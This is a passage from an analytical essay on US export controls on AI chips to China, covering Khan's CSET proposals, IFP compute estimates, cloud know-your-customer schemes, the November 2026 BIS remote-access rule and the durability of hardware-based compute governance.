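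Two things limit what this proves. First, Nvidia kept the Chinese market in those years by designing chips that fell just under the limits. For the A800 and H800, it cut the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and when BIS banned those chips in 2023, it introduced the H20. Second, the boom in AI spending created demand elsewhere on a scale that hardly anyone expected in January 2021.

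The ban was also narrower than the one Khan had warned about. It covered the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputing, and American firms could still sell most other chips to most Chinese buyers. His warning may have been right about a general chip ban, which the United States never tried, but it was too pessimistic if he meant it to apply to a ban on AI chips alone.

Equipment makers lost some sales. The Congressional Research Service puts direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China at $6.8 billion in 2021, $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024. The controls cannot explain the whole decline, because exports fell by a quarter in 2022 and the controls were in force for less than three months of that year.

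### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

The Treasury Department raised this objection before the controls began. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Treasury officials thought China would catch up anyway and wanted it to keep relying on American technology. They argued that without American chips, China would build its own industry and might end up about as capable and much less dependent. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a similar case. The argument resembles Khan and Flynn's reason for continuing civilian chip sales.

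As supporters of the controls replied, Beijing had chosen self-reliance long before, announcing in 2014 that it wanted a world-leading chip industry by 2030. But the controls may still have changed where the money goes. Khan found that 65 percent of an early $12.7 billion in Chinese subsidies went to fabs and only 8 percent to equipment and materials. Huawei now pays for the development of Chinese lithography machines and is pressing SMIC to use them, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Huawei has an obvious reason to do this because it has lost access to foreign fabs, so the critics are probably right here.

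China has been slow to produce its own immersion scanners. In January 2021 Khan wrote that a Shanghai company planned to introduce one soon, but that a prototype can take years to become a commercial product. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that Chinese production began only in the summer of 2026, for limited commercial use. The most important Chinese machine still depends on lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML.

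CSET also estimated in 2021 that China would need at least ten years to develop commercial EUV machines, and that estimate has held so far. In October 2026, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that Chinese EUV technology was in development, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Jo (2026) judges in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that China is still far behind.

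The strongest evidence that the controls set China back is its small output of AI chips. Khan and three colleagues collected estimates of American and Chinese output in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), converting all chips into equivalents of the B300, then Nvidia's best. The estimate for American firms in 2025 was 3.67 million B300 equivalents. Five analysts' estimates for Huawei ranged from 40,000 to 146,000, or 1 to 4 percent of the American total. The forecasts for 2026 were 6.89 million for American firms and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

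Defects are part of the reason. Reports suggested that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips came out usable, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. Even Huawei's figure may overstate what China's fabs can do, because every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

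Khan helped design the controls, so he is not a neutral judge of them, and the output figures come mostly from models of factory capacity. But authoritative Chinese commentators also openly admit a gap in high-end computing power, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?* from ETO, a CSET project that tracks technology.

The controls have probably both pushed Chinese companies to invest in their own machines and, through 2025, left China with far fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have had. Critics could still be right about the 2030s if Chinese scanners become good enough for large-scale production.

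### Khan's 2025 papers on selling Nvidia chips

In 2021 Khan favoured civilian chip sales. By late 2025 he opposed selling China any large quantity of powerful AI chips, whoever the buyer. He and his colleagues wrote the October paper while the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A, a planned Nvidia chip with about half the performance of the B300 at about half the price.

They argued that halving the performance of each chip makes little difference, because AI developers connect thousands of chips and can buy more. They estimated that a Chinese company would pay only about 20 percent more for a B30A system than an American company would for an equally powerful B300 system. Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales of a chip like this would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

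The paper estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. If China smuggled 4 percent of American chips, the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. With B30A sales at Nvidia's old share of business in China, the ratio would be 4 or less. In the most extreme case, China would gain slightly more than the United States.

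IFP's December 2025 paper, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, repeats the analysis for the older H200. The American lead starts at 21 to 49 times, depending on how developers use the newest chips, and unrestricted sales would reduce it to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. Chinese companies would pay about 50 percent more than American ones for an equally powerful training system.

Khan and his colleagues also answered the argument that American sales would take customers from Huawei. They wrote that a shortage of chipmaking machines limited Huawei's production, so it could sell every chip it made whether or not Nvidia was in the market, and that Beijing would reserve some demand for Chinese chips anyway. American chips would therefore add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. On this reasoning, they could oppose sales that Khan had defended in 2020 as a way to keep business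 from Chinese fabs. They still wanted the allies to stop all exports of immersion scanners to China, five years after he and Flynn had first called for tighter lithography controls.

Events in 2026 have supported only part of this analysis. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new US licensing rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, and BIS later approved almost that many. But Khan and his colleagues had expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers and thought Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's weaker chips would probably not last. Beijing restricted the H200 too. They overestimated how much Beijing would value extra computing power in the short run, but were right that Beijing would protect the market for Chinese chips even when better American ones were available.

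## What did this work contribute to governing AI through computing power?

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to train an AI system. Compute governance means overseeing or steering AI development through access to computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for it at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors included staff from OpenAI and several universities and policy institutes.

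The case for governing AI through computing power starts from the fact that a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, while anyone can easily copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model. Large training runs are hard to hide because they often need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Officials can count the chips and measure their speed, and they have few places to watch because only a few companies design and make the best ones. A government could therefore see who is building powerful systems, influence who gets the means to build them, and enforce rules against reckless development.

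Officials also need a law that applies to the sale, and Khan's October 2020 brief is useful because it describes the export rules. Under those rules, most Chinese customers could buy GPUs without a licence, whether the chips came from the United States or from a fab in Taiwan.

An export control can also be in force but block few exports. Khan's licensing figures suggested this, and in January 2021 Khan gave a clearer example. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, it set a presumption of denial for machines "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Nearly all the machines used to make those chips can also make 14 nm chips, so they fell under a case-by-case policy that usually led to approval.

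### Khan's "AI Governance Proposal"

Khan applied this analysis to AI governance in his January 2021 paper, not in the October brief. The proposal is a one-page box (Box 4) headed "An AI Governance Proposal", and it covers leading-edge GPUs, FPGAs and custom training chips built for servers. Khan left out phone chips because only clusters of server chips could train advanced systems, and CPUs because they were too slow and expensive for the work.

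Khan proposed that governments begin by requiring sellers to report who bought AI chips, which types and how many, for all sales to or within "countries of concern". American exporters already had to report some sales to China, Russia and Venezuela, but the requirement didn't cover shipments from other countries. Khan wanted the new reports to include chips inside larger computers, and suggested quarterly filing to limit the burden.

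Khan suggested that the United States and its allies could withhold chips from actors that use AI for military purposes, or that develop it so unsafely or unethically that competitors might neglect safety to keep up. In his example, a foreign government that depends on imported chips starts a large project to find software flaws with AI and use them in cyberattacks. The allies cut off its chips while the United States invests in AI for defence.

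Box 4 gives no test for unsafe development. Sales reports would show that a company owned 10,000 chips, but not what it was training or how carefully, so officials would need other evidence before acting on safety grounds.

Khan compared three ways to impose the reporting and the controls.

| Legal route | Countries needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct product rule, applied to chips made with American machines or software | United States alone | Hard to enforce abroad, and an imposition on allies |
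| Controls on chips leaving the fabs | United States, Taiwan and South Korea | Needs agreement among all three |
| Controls on American chip designs | United States, perhaps with Britain and Israel | Chinese firms could still have their own designs made at TSMC |

Khan called the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful of these, though elsewhere he preferred agreement among the countries with fabs. He noted that an actor who can obtain a trained model needs only the chips to run it. Researchers were publishing many trained models at the time, so limits on training chips would not have kept those models from anyone.

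### Renting chips instead of importing them

Export controls apply when a chip changes hands or crosses a border. A customer who rents computing power sends data to a data centre and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. In Option 8 of the same paper, Khan warned that a Chinese organisation could therefore rent chips it was not allowed to import. It could set up a shell company in the United States and buy from American cloud vendors anonymously, or hide its location behind proxy servers.

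Khan proposed that vendors check the identity and plans of any customer whose purchase exceeded a large threshold. The customer would need a licence whenever exporting the same chips would require one. He did not know which law could best impose these requirements and called for more research. The gap became much more important after October 2022, when the United States stopped sales of its best AI chips to buyers in China.

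*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a fuller version, modelled on the identity checks required of banks. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing and can convert them into total calculations. Under the scheme, a provider would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. The provider would have to finish its checks by the time the customer reached the threshold, or cut off access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a leading AI developer or about as much.

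Khan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access at any time and can see how much computing power the customer uses. A ban would also push Chinese customers towards their own hardware or other countries' providers.

Unlike Khan's, their scheme would also have covered American AI developers and given the US government early warning of advances in capability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put part of this into practice. American developers had to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, and cloud companies had to report foreign customers who used that much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

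### Did later researchers draw on Khan?

Sastry and colleagues cite two of Khan's papers, both from April 2020. They use *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, written with Alexander Mann, to support a sentence about the efficiency of specialised chips. The other paper, written with Flynn, is about keeping China dependent on imported chips. Sastry and colleagues do not cite the October 2020 brief or the January 2021 paper that contains Box 4. They name Tim Hwang's 2018 work as among the first to draw attention to computing power in AI governance.

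Egan and Heim cite nothing by Khan. They do cite a 2023 CSET article on cloud access by Hanna Dohmen and colleagues.

The citations therefore show that the 2024 paper drew on Khan's research on chips and supply chains. Its proposals for a chip registry and for reporting by cloud providers resemble Box 4, and Egan and Heim's scheme resembles Option 8, but these similarities don't establish influence. Khan's ideas could have spread through conversation or other CSET papers, though the reference lists contain no evidence of this.

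### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the cloud gap on 19 November 2026, almost six years after Khan described it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. (The text says "super intelligence" where most people would say "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's term.)

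*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The total covers chips in a single data centre or in several that share work over a network.

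If, after the sale, a data centre begins to serve a covered company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already did so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Data centres, foreign fabs and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, because it did not consider them a comparable security threat.

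The rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury officials had been among the doubters before the October 2022 controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

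BIS answered the legal question that Khan had left open by putting a condition on how a data centre may use an exported chip, rather than by treating a rental as an export. The condition doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States, because they aren't exported. Khan's example, a shell company renting from an American vendor, appears to fall outside the rule if the vendor's data centre is in the United States.

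BIS will also review licence applications case by case, the policy Khan blamed for making earlier controls ineffective. The rule could end large-scale Chinese rentals abroad or merely add paperwork, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

### Can hardware limits last?

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips each year. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model, typically with less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it, or improve its answers by letting it run longer on each one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews these problems and concludes that officials will have to keep adjusting any threshold based on training compute and eventually add tests of what models can do.

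This objection is strongest against rules that count only training computation. The BIS threshold measures the capacity of the chips a customer can use, whether to train a model or run it, so it also accounts for extra computation when the model runs. More efficient algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. Export controls may therefore keep a rival behind the leaders for some time, but they cannot permanently deny it any particular capability.

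Developers might also do without large clusters. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the leading models. A customer could also divide its work among providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a large language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres, but a customer that rents smaller amounts from unconnected companies might still stay under the limit.

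Mueller, the most sceptical writer Ansari cites, describes AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and argues that governing it would require control over computing in general. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. Their approach answers Mueller's objection only as long as dangerous systems need industrial quantities of chips.

Hardware that governments could monitor after a sale would help, but most of it does not exist yet. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Export controls and cloud billing records already work, and customer checks and chip registries need only ordinary engineering. Software could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from known servers, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. Meters that count a chip's calculations and switches that disable it remotely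 still need research.

One estimate is that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then China may make enough of its own chips to ignore the features. Khan's proposals avoid this delay because they rely on sales records, customer checks and licences, but regulators can learn little from these about what a buyer does with the chips.

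### Rivals abroad and developers at home

Withholding chips from a foreign rival does not ensure that American developers act safely. Khan's reporting requirement applied only to countries of concern, and an American company needs no export licence to train a model at home. The revoked executive order was the closest the United States came to using computing power to oversee its own developers.

Egan and Heim argued that enforcing export controls and overseeing domestic AI companies require much of the same monitoring. A cloud provider that knows who its large customers are and tracks their usage can enforce an export ban, and it can also tell a regulator when a domestic company begins an unusually large training run. This is a good argument for setting up the monitoring, but governments still have to choose to use it at home.

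The two aims can also conflict. Sastry and colleagues warn that export restrictions can worsen international tensions and give the targeted country more reason to make its own chips, which other countries could not oversee. Ansari adds that countries importing chips will resist hardware that a few producing states could switch off. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot shut them down remotely.

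Box 4 depended on continued civilian sales, because a Chinese company that could buy chips freely would have something to lose if it developed AI recklessly. Once the United States refuses to sell to any Chinese company, it has little left to withhold from a reckless one. Case-by-case licences could restore some of that leverage if BIS made approval depend on how safely a company develops its models. But BIS justifies the 2026 rule by citing weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, and it applies the rule according to where a company or its parent has its headquarters.
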